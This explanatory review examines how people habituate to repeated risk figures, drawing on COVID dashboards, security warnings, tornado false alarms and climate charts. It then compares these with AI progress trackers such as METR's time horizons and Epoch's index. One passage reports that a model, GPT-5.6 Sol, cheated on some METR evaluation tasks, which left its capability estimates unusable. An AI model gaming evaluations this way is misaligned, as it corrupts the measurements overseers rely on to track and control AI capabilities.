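A survey question about the virus reminds people of it. Chan, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Variability in the psychological impact of four waves of COVID-19*, avoided this problem by studying what people brought up themselves in text messages to Open Up, a free counselling service in Hong Kong for people aged 11 to 35. They had transcripts of 60,775 usable sessions between January 2019 and January 2021, 34,781 of them from the start of 2020 onwards. The person seeking help mentioned the pandemic in 5,103 of these later sessions, and in nearly four in five of those 5,103 also mentioned symptoms of depression, trauma, anxiety or sleep disorders.

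Chan and colleagues compared mentions of the pandemic with daily reported cases in Hong Kong's four waves. Previous research gave them reason to expect either that repeated stress would make people more sensitive to new stress or that people would get used to it.

| Wave | Dates | Did mentions follow daily cases? |
|---|---|---|
| First | 24 January to 14 February 2020 | Yes, one day later |
| Second | 17 March to 11 April 2020 | No daily model fitted, though weekly mentions rose |
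| Third | 1 July to 30 August 2020 | Yes |
| Fourth | 20 November 2020 to 28 January 2021 | Hardly at all |

Chan and colleagues also used the first three waves to forecast the fourth. Their model predicted that mentions would rise from 85 to 148 sessions a week in late November and to 156 in early December, but the actual numbers were lower. They conclude that people had habituated and regard this as a form of resilience, which it may well be for a frightened teenager. As far as the researchers could tell, the city's residents had not grown careless.

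The sequence only partly fits habituation. The second wave came a month after the first and the third nearly three months after the second, so the response may have been weak in the second wave and returned in the third because the break was longer. But the fourth wave also followed a break of nearly three months, so a habituated response should have returned at least briefly. Vaccine news is another possible reason for the calm in the fourth wave, although Hong Kong's own vaccinations began only in late February 2021 and its young people were sceptical of them.

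A simpler explanation is that the weekly number of sessions on Open Up dropped markedly in late November 2020, just as the fourth wave began. The forecast was for the number of sessions that mentioned the pandemic, so it would have been too high even if the same share of young people had kept talking about it. Forecasting the share of sessions would have avoided this problem. Because Open Up is anonymous, Chan and colleagues couldn't tell whether particular people had become less worried or whether worried people had stopped writing in.

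### Fading attention without a lockdown

The first weeks of the 2009 H1N1 (swine flu) pandemic serve as a comparison because people had almost no restrictions to tire of. Ibuka, Chapman and colleagues (2010), in *The dynamics of risk perceptions and precautionary behavior*, surveyed 1,290 US adults between 28 April and 27 May 2009, with new respondents each day. Only 4.4% had changed travel plans because of the outbreak and 2.1% had stayed home from work.

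Over that month, as confirmed cases rose, respondents came to think it slightly more likely that the virus would reach their community or that they would meet someone infected. But they expected fewer deaths worldwide, and fewer of them were interested in a vaccine or preventive drugs. Their attention also fell, with fewer saying that they were following the news more closely or had searched online for more information. Respondents in states with more cases per person also thought infection more likely, but they were no more likely to seek information or take precautions.

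Fatigue with rules can't explain this drop in information seeking, but other things can. Respondents may have learned that the disease was milder than they feared, in which case looking up less would be rational updating. They were also exposed to much less news, as US newspapers printed 408 articles about flu on 30 April and 22 on 25 May, though the number of articles was only weakly correlated with information seeking at the individual level (r = 0.09). If habituation played a part, it happened within four weeks.

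One of the two questions about information asked whether respondents had ever searched the internet about the outbreak. People who have searched once can't later become people who never have, so a falling share of searchers would have to mean that the later respondents were different people or had forgotten. The decline in attention is more believable for the other question, which asked whether people were currently following the news more closely. The survey firm also invited 45,786 people to get 1,290 complete answers, although it turned some away once each day's quota was full.

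### How people describe their own fading alarm

Farrell, Durand and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring barriers and facilitators of physical distancing*, interviewed 25 people in Ireland by phone between 28 September and 22 October 2020. Ireland's total confirmed cases rose from 735 to 1,122 per 100,000 people during those weeks, but the interviewees described feeling less alarmed than in the spring. The researchers cite an Irish poll in which 54% of people reported worry in March and 35% in September.

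Farrell and colleagues group these accounts under the heading "Habituation to threat", but the interviewees gave different reasons. A 25-year-old student said that people knew more about the virus and that "the urgency has gone out of it, the panic", which sounds like rational updating. A 24-year-old casual worker had relaxed because he was "emotionally worn down", which is fatigue. Another student at first refused invitations to houses where a parent was ill, but eventually gave in and went for a cup of tea. Some had heard about the risks for months without seeing the consequences in their own lives, and such people may reasonably lower their estimate of the danger or may become complacent.

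The clearest case of habituation was with signs. Interviewees felt that distancing posters and floor markings had lost their effect because they had been in place for so long. A 43-year-old woman said it was almost as if the yellow crosses on the floor "have gotten a bit grubby, so it must be over". Her remark also suggests that people can treat the age of a warning as information about the danger. She might have noticed clean tape again, and might also have taken it as a sign that somebody still thought the rule mattered.

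Twelve of the 25 interviewees were aged 18 to 24, and all 25 had volunteered. Interviews like these can show which reasons people give, but not how common each reason is.

### What self-reports can show about habituation to numbers

Of these methods, only surveys and interviews ask people directly what they feel and believe. They can distinguish someone who is frightened and tired from someone who is calm, which a record of movements cannot. They are much less suited to detecting habituation, because it is hard for people to report that they have stopped noticing something. Someone who last thought about the case count in August may answer in October that she is very worried, because the question has just made her think about it. Measuring her worry this way would underestimate how far her everyday response had faded.

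People also tend to overrate their own behaviour. Farrell and colleagues cite a study in which 81% of Irish respondents believed they followed the rules better than others did. In Petherick and colleagues' data, self-reported distancing fell by 15% from its starting level, while the phone measures fell by 44% to 46% from theirs. This comparison is rough, because the two sets of countries differ and a change in questionnaire scores isn't equivalent to a change in shop visits, but it suggests that surveys of behaviour may understate a decline.

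The larger gap in this evidence is that researchers didn't record how often each person had seen the daily figures. They asked people how worried and tired they were and which rules they supported, then compared the answers with the date or the national case count. Asking about exposure would help, particularly if respondents also rated how alarming they found an actual case count. But people choose how often they look. In the Western Cape survey, older visitors checked the dashboard most often and were also in the most danger. If daily readers rated a figure as more alarming than occasional readers did, their greater danger could be hiding the effect of repetition. To isolate that effect, researchers would have to randomly assign people to see the figures often or rarely.

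## Controlled experiments on repeated warnings and changing displays

Several groups of researchers have run randomized experiments on repeated warnings and on different charts of the same data. These experiments can establish cause and effect, which surveys and phone records cannot. But they lasted between a few minutes and three weeks, and few participants had much to lose.

### A chart that people misread

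*Interpreting time-series COVID data* (Harman, Weinhardt and colleagues, 2021) reports the experiment most like a case dashboard. In the autumn of 2020, the researchers showed 551 students in Louisiana and Calgary a chart of a simulated epidemic, adding one week of data at a time, and asked them to imagine it described their own city. After each of the nine weeks of data, the students rated from 1 to 5 how concerned they would be about catching the virus and how likely they would be to take five precautions, such as wearing a mask.

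The chart was hard to read because new cases and active cases peak at different times. New cases are people who have just tested positive, while active cases are everyone still infected. Harman and colleagues compare active cases to the water in a bathtub, which keeps rising as long as more runs in than drains out, even while someone is closing the tap. Suppose new cases in five weeks are 400, 800, 1,000, 900 and 600, and each person stays infected for two weeks. Active cases are then 1,800 in the third week, 1,900 in the fourth and 1,500 in the fifth. In the simulated epidemic, too, new cases peaked in week 3 and active cases in week 4.

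The control group saw one line for new cases and one for resolved cases (recoveries and deaths), so they had to work out active cases themselves. The other three groups saw active cases in some form. The table gives average ratings for the two key weeks.

| Display | Concern, week 3 | Concern, week 4 | Precautions, week 3 | Precautions, week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New and resolved cases only (control) | 3.88 | 3.14 | 4.29 | 3.94 |
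| Active cases added as a number above the chart | 3.99 | 3.40 | 4.31 | 4.09 |
| Active cases added in a second chart | 4.07 | 3.63 | 4.29 | 4.12 |
| All three lines on one chart, with a table of figures | 4.03 | 4.00 | 4.27 | 4.27 |

In the control group, more than 60% of the students became less concerned just as active cases peaked. Adding either the correct number or a second chart made concern fall less, but only the combined display kept it steady. Harman and colleagues think the shared scale mattered most, because it put the line for active cases far above the line for new ones. They can't be sure, since the combined display also had a table of weekly figures that the others lacked.

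The control group still paid attention to the chart but focused on the wrong line, since their concern followed new cases (r = 0.49) much more closely than active cases (r = 0.27). With the combined display, the two correlations were nearly equal, at 0.46 and 0.41.

This misreading is easy to mistake for habituation, because people see the same kind of chart week after week and their concern drops while the danger is still growing. But all four groups had seen the same number of weeks, so repetition alone can't explain why only one of them stayed concerned. Weitz and colleagues found that people in most of the US states they studied began going out more before deaths peaked, and attributed this to fatigue. Misreading could also explain some of it. New cases turn down before deaths do, so anyone who judged the danger by new cases would have gone out sooner, even without fatigue.

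It is less certain that the students were wrong to relax. People can count as active cases for some time after they stop being infectious, so the risk of catching the virus may peak before the number of active cases does. If so, some of the control group's relief was reasonable, and the combined display kept students worried slightly too long.

The charts resembled those on a real dashboard, and the students were living through a real pandemic. But they went through the nine weeks in a single session and lost nothing if they misjudged the simulated risk. The experiment shows how people read a curve when it changes direction, but it provides little evidence of how they would read the tenth curve after two years.

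### Security warnings that people stop seeing

Researchers in computer security have studied habituation more directly, because users click past warnings about unsafe websites and downloads. Bonnie Anderson, Anthony Vance and Brock Kirwan, then all at Brigham Young University, studied it with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues report in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* that activity in the brain's visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning, and further with more repetitions. The drop was smaller for "polymorphic" warnings, which change their appearance each time.

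In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues tested whether people recover from habituation overnight. They scanned the brains of 15 people aged 19 to 29 at the same time on five consecutive days, while a camera tracked their eyes. Each day the participants saw 260 images for three seconds each and rated how serious the warnings among them were. Twenty warnings looked the same every time, while another twenty appeared with a new symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom. Both sets were shown four times a day. The researchers also added 20 images each day that nobody had seen before. Tiredness would have weakened responses to these as well, so comparing them with the repeated warnings separated habituation from tiredness.

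Participants looked at an average of 9.1 points per image on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth, with the largest drop after the first day. The average rose by about 0.37 points overnight, roughly half of what it typically fell over a day's four viewings. The criteria for habituation require this kind of partial recovery. The scans showed recovery on most days but none on the fifth. It is unclear whether recovery shrinks with time, because the eye-tracking result was borderline and the statistical test on the scans did not confirm a decline.

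The number of points where people's eyes settled fell for both fixed and changing warnings, but changing the warnings slowed the decline by about a third within a day and by about a fifth over the week.

People may look less at a warning and still heed it. To test this, Vance and colleagues built an Android app store and asked students to install and rank three of its apps on their own phones every weekday for three weeks. Before each installation, a warning listed what the app would be allowed to do. Some apps requested permission to delete the user's photos, record sound at any time, sell browsing data or charge purchases to a credit card. The researchers told students never to install these apps and said that anyone who reviewed too many of them might lose course credit. They also told the students, falsely, that they had no connection with the store and could not vouch for its apps.

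The warning always looked the same for 55 students and changed appearance each time for 47. Both groups began by rejecting 87% of the risky apps. By the end, students with the fixed warning rejected 55%, while students with the changing warning rejected 76%. Because students were randomly assigned to a warning, and the rules and apps were the same, the 21-point gap is good evidence that a fixed appearance weakens people's responses to warnings as well as their visual attention to them. The odds of rejecting a risky app also roughly doubled after a break of a day or more, although this estimate is imprecise.

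The experiment comes close to the clean test of habituation described earlier, in which the display changes but the information stays the same. However, its warnings varied from the start, so it shows that variety can slow a decline but doesn't test whether a redesign can reverse one. Variety may also have worked partly by making each warning more noticeable, apart from any effect on habituation.

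Adherence fell 11 points even among students who saw changing warnings, and habituation is only one possible explanation. The researchers had secretly made sure the apps were safe. A student who installed an app that claimed the right to delete his photos, and still had them all a week later, had some reason to take the next warning less seriously. Rejecting an app also meant finding another, which was a small daily burden. The 32-point fall among students who saw the fixed warning therefore probably combined habituation, a lower estimate of the risk, and fatigue.

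Vance and colleagues excluded 32 of the original 134 students because they dropped out within the first week. The equivalent dropouts for a dashboard are readers who stop opening the page, and losing them may be the most important effect.

Over the three weeks, each student saw about 71 warnings, as many exposures as a daily dashboard reader would get in ten weeks. Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017) argue in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* that single-session experiments are valid substitutes for longer ones, because the same pattern held over a working week. But a working week is a small part of a crisis that lasts two or three years, and a daily reader has more time to recover between viewings than the students had.

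Security warnings also differ from dashboards. A warning interrupts people in the middle of another task, requires a decision, and looks nearly identical each time, which gives them reason to stop reading it. It still appears in front of people who have grown used to it, however. The stakes in the app store experiment were closer to real life than in the others because the students believed their own phones and grades were at risk, but those stakes were still far lower than those of a deadly virus.

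### A yes-or-no record of gradual change

Another way to restore attention, besides changing a chart's appearance, is to change what it measures. Liu, Snell and colleagues, in *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, told people about a fictional town with cold winters and a lake where the residents skated. One group saw a graph of each winter's average temperature from 1939 to 2019, and the other saw a record of whether the lake had frozen each winter. The researchers made the graphs in pairs so that the trend over time was equally strong in both.

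They recruited 799 Americans online and analysed 766 after excluding people who failed an attention check or spent under two seconds on the graph. On a scale from 1 to 10, those who saw the lake record rated the town's climate impact at 7.5 on average, against 6.6 for those who saw temperatures. The published version, *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, gives the effect as 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54). If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who saw the lake record would give the higher rating about 61% of the time. The lake group also thought the temperature had changed more (7.3 against 6.6), even though they had not seen any temperatures.

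Liu and colleagues suggest that a yes-or-no record creates an illusion of sudden change. In a second experiment, they generated data with a constant rate of change and asked 398 recruits whether the data contained a point that broke sharply with the usual pattern. Of those who saw the lake record, 73% thought it did, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures. People who perceived a sudden change also rated the impact higher, at 7.65 against 6.7 for everyone else.

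The researchers then built a statistical model that looks for the year of a sudden change, using Bayes' rule:

P(change in year i | data) ∝ P(data | change in year i) × P(change in year i)

The left side is the probability that the pattern changed in year i, given the record. The first term on the right is how likely the record would be if winters up to year i followed one pattern and later winters another. The last term is how likely a change in that year seemed beforehand, which the researchers set equal for every year. For the lake, the pattern is the chance of freezing, which can differ before and after the change. For temperature, it is the average, and winter temperatures vary around it by the same amount before and after the change.

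On 30 pairs of gradual records, the model, like people, concentrated the probability of a sudden change on fewer years for the lake than for the temperatures. Temperatures vary widely from winter to winter, so a few warm winters can be ordinary scatter. A run of winters without ice is harder to explain by chance, so a drop in the chance of freezing becomes the better explanation. When the researchers made the model assume too little scatter in the temperatures, it assigned higher probability to sudden changes in those as well. The illusion may therefore come partly from the yes-or-no data and not only from a human weakness.

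A frozen lake also means more to people than a temperature, which could by itself raise the ratings. To test this, the researchers showed 200 people the same yes-or-no data, labelled either as whether the lake froze or as whether the temperature was above 29°F. The choice of label mattered when the trend was unclear but made little difference when it was obvious. A final experiment with 247 recruits used records from five real lakes and found a gap of the same size, 7.76 against 6.71. But the researchers had chosen the five lakes with the strongest trends, so the result may not extend to records where the change is harder to see.

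The lake record left more people believing in a sudden change that had not happened, so some of the extra concern rested on a mistake. Their concern may still have been closer to the right level if people usually underrate gradual warming, but the experiment had no standard for how concerned people should be.

The stimulus resembles a dashboard in that it charts slow change over many years, but participants saw eighty years of data at once, spent about two minutes looking at it and answering a few questions, and were paid 40 cents. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this difference and that they did not test whether people would get used to yes-or-no data. People might, because once a lake has stopped freezing for good, the record is the same every winter. That is closer to the unchanging stimulus that people learn to ignore than a temperature that keeps rising. A yes-or-no display could therefore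 produce more concern on the day a threshold is crossed and less a few years later.

### False alarms and the loss of trust

People may also ignore a warning because earlier ones were false alarms, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. This can be rational, because each false alarm makes the next warning weaker evidence of danger.

In LeClerc and Joslyn's *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), participants decided over a series of trials whether to salt a town's roads in winter. Before each decision, they read a forecast of the overnight low temperature and a decision aid's recommendation. Not salting brought a large penalty if the temperature fell below freezing. The researchers varied between groups how often the aid recommended salt on nights that turned out too warm for ice. According to a press release carried by InsuranceNewsNet, *Bad Weather Warnings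 Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015), 354 people took part and the cry-wolf effect was significant but moderate.

People made worse decisions when the rate of false alarms was very high or very low. Lowering the rate slightly made no significant difference. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast improved their decisions and made them more willing to follow the advice.

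A good adviser must give many false alarms when a precaution costs much less than the harm it prevents. Suppose salting a road costs a town $1,000 a night and leaving an icy road unsalted costs $10,000. Salting is worthwhile whenever the chance of ice is above 10%, so on nights when the chance is just over 10%, about nine in ten recommendations to salt will look mistaken the next morning. The town will see a string of errors if it gets only the recommendations, but if it is also told the chance of ice, it can see that a warm night doesn't prove the forecast wrong.

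The experiment has the repetition that the climate study lacks, but participants make a winter's worth of decisions in one session, and the penalties exist only within the task. They also receive a recommended action, which a case count doesn't provide. The closest equivalent on a dashboard is a forecast of the next wave, and a count of past cases can't be a false alarm in the same sense.

Researchers can use tornado warnings in the United States to study the effects of repeated warnings over years, when people's lives are at stake. About three in four of these warnings are false alarms. Studies that compare counties by their false alarm ratio, the share of warnings without a tornado, have produced conflicting results.

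Simmons and Sutter, in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, used differences in the false alarm ratio across the country to explain how many people tornadoes killed or injured. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) summarises their finding as a 29% to 40% increase in the likelihood of deaths and injuries where the ratio was high. Simmons and Sutter did not observe whether people took shelter.

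Trainor and colleagues surveyed 804 households by telephone within weeks of 17 severe weather events between 2008 and 2010, in counties where the authorities had issued a warning or a tornado had struck. Residents of counties with more false alarms were less likely to report having taken protective action. But residents' estimates of how common false alarms were did not depend on the actual rate, so it is not obvious how that rate could have changed their behaviour. They might have absorbed it without being able to put a number on it, or counties with many false alarms might differ in some other way, such as having weaker storms. The sample was also older than the population, with 31% of respondents over 65 against an average of 13% in the counties surveyed, and only 11% of the households called gave an interview.

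Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such effect. In the summer of 2016 they ran four online surveys of 4,162 adults in the south-eastern states, where most US tornado deaths occur. Neither the county's actual false alarm ratio nor the number of warnings in the previous five years predicted whether people said they had taken protective action. People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to say they had acted, perhaps because those who follow the weather closely notice false alarms and also take shelter.

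Several differences could explain why these studies disagree. Lim and colleagues relied on what people remembered doing, and those memories may have been years old. Their data also had little variation, because the average participant lived in a county where 87% or 88% of warnings had been false, and in about 30% of cases all of them had been. A difference between 80% and 95% may be too small for anyone to notice. The studies also measured different outcomes, and a family can take some protective action, such as looking for more information, and still get hurt. Because one survey had a low response rate and the other covered a narrow range of false-alarm rates, the evidence supports some cry-wolf effect in some places, but not a reliable estimate of its size. In Ukraine, people's response to air-raid alerts declined about as much where the alerts had been reliable, so false alarms can't be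 the only reason people stop responding to warnings.

The number of warnings matters more for habituation than the share that were false. Lim and colleagues found that people in counties with more warnings were no less likely to act, which is mild evidence against habituation to tornado warnings. But counties averaged about 12.6 warnings in five years, or one every five months. Someone who checked a case count every day would see that many updates in two weeks. The tornado studies cover as long a period as a long crisis, and a more urgent threat, but they involve far too few repetitions to show how people respond after seeing the same kind of number hundreds of times.

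### The missing experiment

None of these studies randomly assigned people to see the same series often or rarely over a long period. The nearest precedent is a 2014 online experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, summarised by Vance and colleagues. It showed people a dialog box at one of four frequencies and then changed its message. The proportion who noticed the change at once was three times lower at the higher frequency. The experiment showed a direct effect of repetition, but only within a single session.

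A long experiment would randomly assign several thousand people to see a real data series every day, every week or every month for at least a year. On certain days, everyone would see the same figure and report how worried they were, how dangerous they thought the situation was and what they planned to do. If the daily group reacted less, the cause would be how often they had seen the series, because people were assigned to the groups at random.

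Daily viewers' calmer response could still be rational updating rather than habituation, because they would have had more chances to learn what a typical rise looks like. Giving all the groups the same monthly briefing on the danger would narrow this difference in knowledge. Monthly viewers would also see larger jumps between viewings than daily viewers would, and people might react to the size of the jump. Showing everyone the same chart of the full series on the test days would reduce this problem.

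A fourth group could see the figures every day in a layout that kept changing. If they reacted more strongly than the other daily viewers, extra knowledge could not explain the difference, since both groups would have seen the same numbers equally often. A fifth group could stop viewing the figures for two months and then resume, to test whether the response recovers. The researchers would need a series that the news rarely covers, such as the level of a regional aquifer, because during a pandemic the monthly group would hear the daily count on television anyway. But people would have less reason to be afraid of such a series, so the result might not carry over to a virus.

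Some people in the daily group would stop looking after a few weeks. The researchers should keep sending them the test questions and should not replace them with more diligent participants or drop them from the analysis.

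## How AI progress trackers compare with case dashboards

An experiment on habituation needs a series of numbers that the news mostly ignores, and AI progress trackers come closer to that than COVID-19 case counts did. Most people have probably never opened a tracker. Those who do, many of them researchers, investors and journalists, may keep looking at the same few charts for years. Evidence from the pandemic applies to these users only to the extent that trackers resemble case dashboards, and several of the differences should change how fast a response fades.

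### Three trackers in late 2026

METR began work in 2023 to give the public and policymakers independent evidence of how fast AI was advancing, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*. Its best-known measure, the time horizon, uses tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled people to attempt most of the tasks and notes how long they take, then gives the same tasks to AI systems and fits a curve to each system's results. The curve has the form

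P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where P is the chance that the system completes a task, t is the time the task takes a skilled person, h is the horizon, and b is how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. The horizon therefore measures how hard a task the system can manage. It doesn't measure how long the system works, which is usually several times less than a person would need.

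METR also publishes an 80% horizon, the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance of success, but headlines use the longer 50% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, the 50% horizon is about 12 hours and the 80% horizon is about 70 minutes, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a reference page based on METR's data file.

METR updates its tracker when it has something to add, and warns that it may skip some releases because one evaluation usually takes at least a week or two. Its log lists 15 dates on which it added models between March 2025 and May 2026, about one a month. The last addition, on 8 May, was an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with an estimated time horizon of about 17 hours. That day METR also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks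 take people that long.

The log still ended there when Metavert checked it on 6 October. METR had since evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model cheated on some tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these figures robust.

On 20 November, more than six months after the last entry in that log, METR released an updated plot. It accompanies *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a longer analysis by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did worse on tasks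 that required judgement. For example, when METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the results useful.

Epoch AI built its Capabilities Index to combine results from several tests, because a single test stops distinguishing between models once the best of them score close to 100%. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch set it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. A model gets a score once it has results on at least four tests, so the index changes as models are released rather than on a fixed schedule. Epoch recalculates all the scores together as results arrive, so an old model's score can shift slightly even if its own results have not changed.

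OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took the lead on Epoch's index with 167 in September 2026. Globaia, a public site with charts about AI risk, republishes the index and puts the leading model at 174. But it gives the original GPT-4 a score of 122, compared with about 126 in Epoch's September table. A reader comparing the two sites can't tell how much of the difference is progress and how much is a change in the scale.

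Anthropic's R&D Automation Index comes closer to what many people worry about, AI building better AI. It measures the share of Anthropic's AI research that its model Claude "leads" under human supervision. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic put the share at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February, and noted that its own models had done the rating. Few people are likely to have seen this index often enough to get used to it.

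Outsiders have been able to check the wider claim of acceleration, though not that percentage. Researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers must largely trust METR's judgement.

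OpenAI reports on its own research in much the same way. In *Research acceleration*, the second of these reports, the company estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. OpenAI believes that AI companies should have to publish indicators like these. If governments required this, readers would have many more trackers to follow.

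### What a monthly visitor sees

Suppose a civil servant checks METR's and Epoch's pages on the first of each month. Epoch AI calculates that the best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, or about 1.2 points a month. A horizon that doubles every four months grows by about 19% a month. The table is based on the assumption that both trends continue smoothly from a score of 167 and a horizon of 12 hours.

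| Months since first visit | Epoch's index | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 167 | 12 hours |
| 1 | 168.2 | 14.3 hours |
| 3 | 170.5 | 20.2 hours |
| 6 | 174 | 33.9 hours |
| 12 | 181 | 96 hours |

After a year, Epoch's index is 8% higher and METR's horizon is eight times as long, yet both may reflect the same progress. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's horizon. At that rate, the index's gain of 14 points a year corresponds to 2.8 doublings, or one every 130 days. The current fit to METR's data gives one doubling every 129 days.

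The 8% is not meaningful, because the scale's zero is arbitrary. If Epoch subtracted 100 from every score, the same 14 points would be a rise of 21%. Visitors may still react to the scores as they would to any other numbers. If they notice only changes above some fixed percentage, as Weber found for the senses, they could easily miss a monthly rise of 0.7%.

The horizon should sustain people's response better. By the logarithmic law, 19% growth adds about 0.17k to the response each month, whether the horizon is 12 hours or 96. Under psychophysical numbing, each monthly increase would therefore feel about as large as the last, even though it adds more hours.

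Real readings are much less smooth than those in the table. In Epoch's September table, the 90% range for the leading model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, ran from 159.3 to 165.8, a span equal to more than five months of progress. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 was wider still, from 5 to 66 hours, and quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Visitors are often right to disregard one month's change in either series.

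Equal steps on METR's chart also don't represent equal gains in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of the time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on the usual logarithmic chart. A reader who got used to the slope of the line in 2024, when the leading models were in the easier range, would underestimate the progress that the same slope has represented since.

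### When every few weeks bring a record

A new model took the lead on Epoch's index 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, or about once every seven and a half weeks. The lead passed to a different company nine of those times, and OpenAI beat its own record the other eight. Globaia counts 12 changes of company, but its period starts earlier, in March 2023, and ends later.

These records differed greatly in size. Four of them beat the previous best by less than a point, which is well within the margin of error. OpenAI's o1-mini and o1, early examples of models trained to reason through a problem before answering, added 6.6 and 6.0 points in September and December 2024. No record between then and June 2026 added more than 3.2. A newspaper that announced each one as a "new record" would have described gains of 0.3 and 6.6 points in the same words, giving its readers good reason to stop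 noticing the phrase.

Together, the 17 records raised the index by 36 points, or about seven doublings of the time horizon by Epoch's rough conversion. People who learned to ignore each announcement could have missed the entire increase.

A reader who already knows the trend, though, learns little from a new record that falls on it. She can check the index twice a year and miss nothing important, much as someone could follow an epidemic by opening the case map once a week. But a predictable rise can be as dangerous as a surprising one, so she would be wrong to become less concerned just because the numbers no longer surprise her.

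A new tracker entry can lead an expert to rethink a forecast. In January 2026, when the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted that it would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of falling short of 15. On 5 March, after Claude Opus 4.6 was measured at about 12 hours, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative, though she warned against taking the new figure literally. In May, Claude Mythos Preview passed 15 hours, with more than seven months of the year left.

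Cotra had seen many earlier entries on the chart, but she still changed her mind when a new one broke the pattern. This kind of rational updating is easier for someone who has written down what she expects. Other readers may have only a vague sense that AI keeps getting better, which almost any new entry will confirm.

Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, who work on the International AI Safety Report, an assessment backed by 30 countries, describe a related difficulty in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. They write that abilities that would have been startling a year earlier had become "footnotes in product updates", and that this normalisation makes it hard to keep a calibrated view of how fast AI is improving. They do not measure public reactions, and they are describing how people get used to AI tools as well as to reports about them. An office worker who uses a chatbot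 every day may stop finding it remarkable without ever having seen a tracker.

### Which differences should speed up habituation

The table compares AI progress trackers with case dashboards feature by feature. The last column gives the effect that the criteria for habituation would predict for trackers, relative to case dashboards.

| Feature | Case dashboard | AI progress tracker | Predicted habituation to the tracker |
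|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of new figures | Daily or hourly | About monthly, sometimes less | Slower |
| Repetition of old figures | Replaced the next day | The same chart circulates for weeks | Faster for heavy users of social media |
| Direction | Up and down | Only up | Faster |
| Personal exposure | Figures for the reader's own area | One figure for the whole world | Faster, except for some occupations |
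| What a reader can do | Avoid crowds, wear a mask | Little that helps at once | Faster |
| Visible harm | Illness and deaths nearby | Occasional incidents | Faster between incidents |
| Audience | Anyone | Mostly specialists and investors | Unclear |

The strongest reason to expect slower habituation to AI progress trackers is that their figures rarely change. Between March 2025 and May 2026, someone who opened METR's page after every addition would have seen it 15 times, while a daily reader of a case dashboard would have seen more than 400 updates over the same length of time. Longer gaps between updates also give readers' responses more time to recover.

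But people also see the chart elsewhere. Witkin writes in *Against the METR graph* that screenshots of it have been "posted and reposted to death on X", and publications that cover AI cite it regularly. A chart that appears thirty times between two updates is the same each time, which makes it more like the trains beside the railway than a case count is. An investor who spends all day on social media may therefore habituate to METR's chart faster than the update log suggests.

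Case counts fell as well as rose. In the Western Cape, views of the dashboard dropped during a lull and increased again in the second wave. A chart of record scores, like the running total on the Johns Hopkins map, can't fall, so its only lulls are gaps in publication, such as the six months after METR's entry of 8 May. After that gap, a habituated response should have been stronger in late November than in May, but nobody could have isolated the effect because the new plot also used new tasks and covered a longer range.

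Most case dashboards let people look up their own country or county. During the 2009 swine flu outbreak, Americans in states with more cases thought they were more likely to be infected. Ukrainians have also responded more to air alerts near the front line. AI trackers give one figure for each model, with no breakdown by reader. They are most personally relevant to programmers and people who work in cybersecurity, whose jobs resemble METR's tasks. These readers may find each new entry more alarming and habituate more slowly, as the criteria for habituation would predict for a stronger stimulus.

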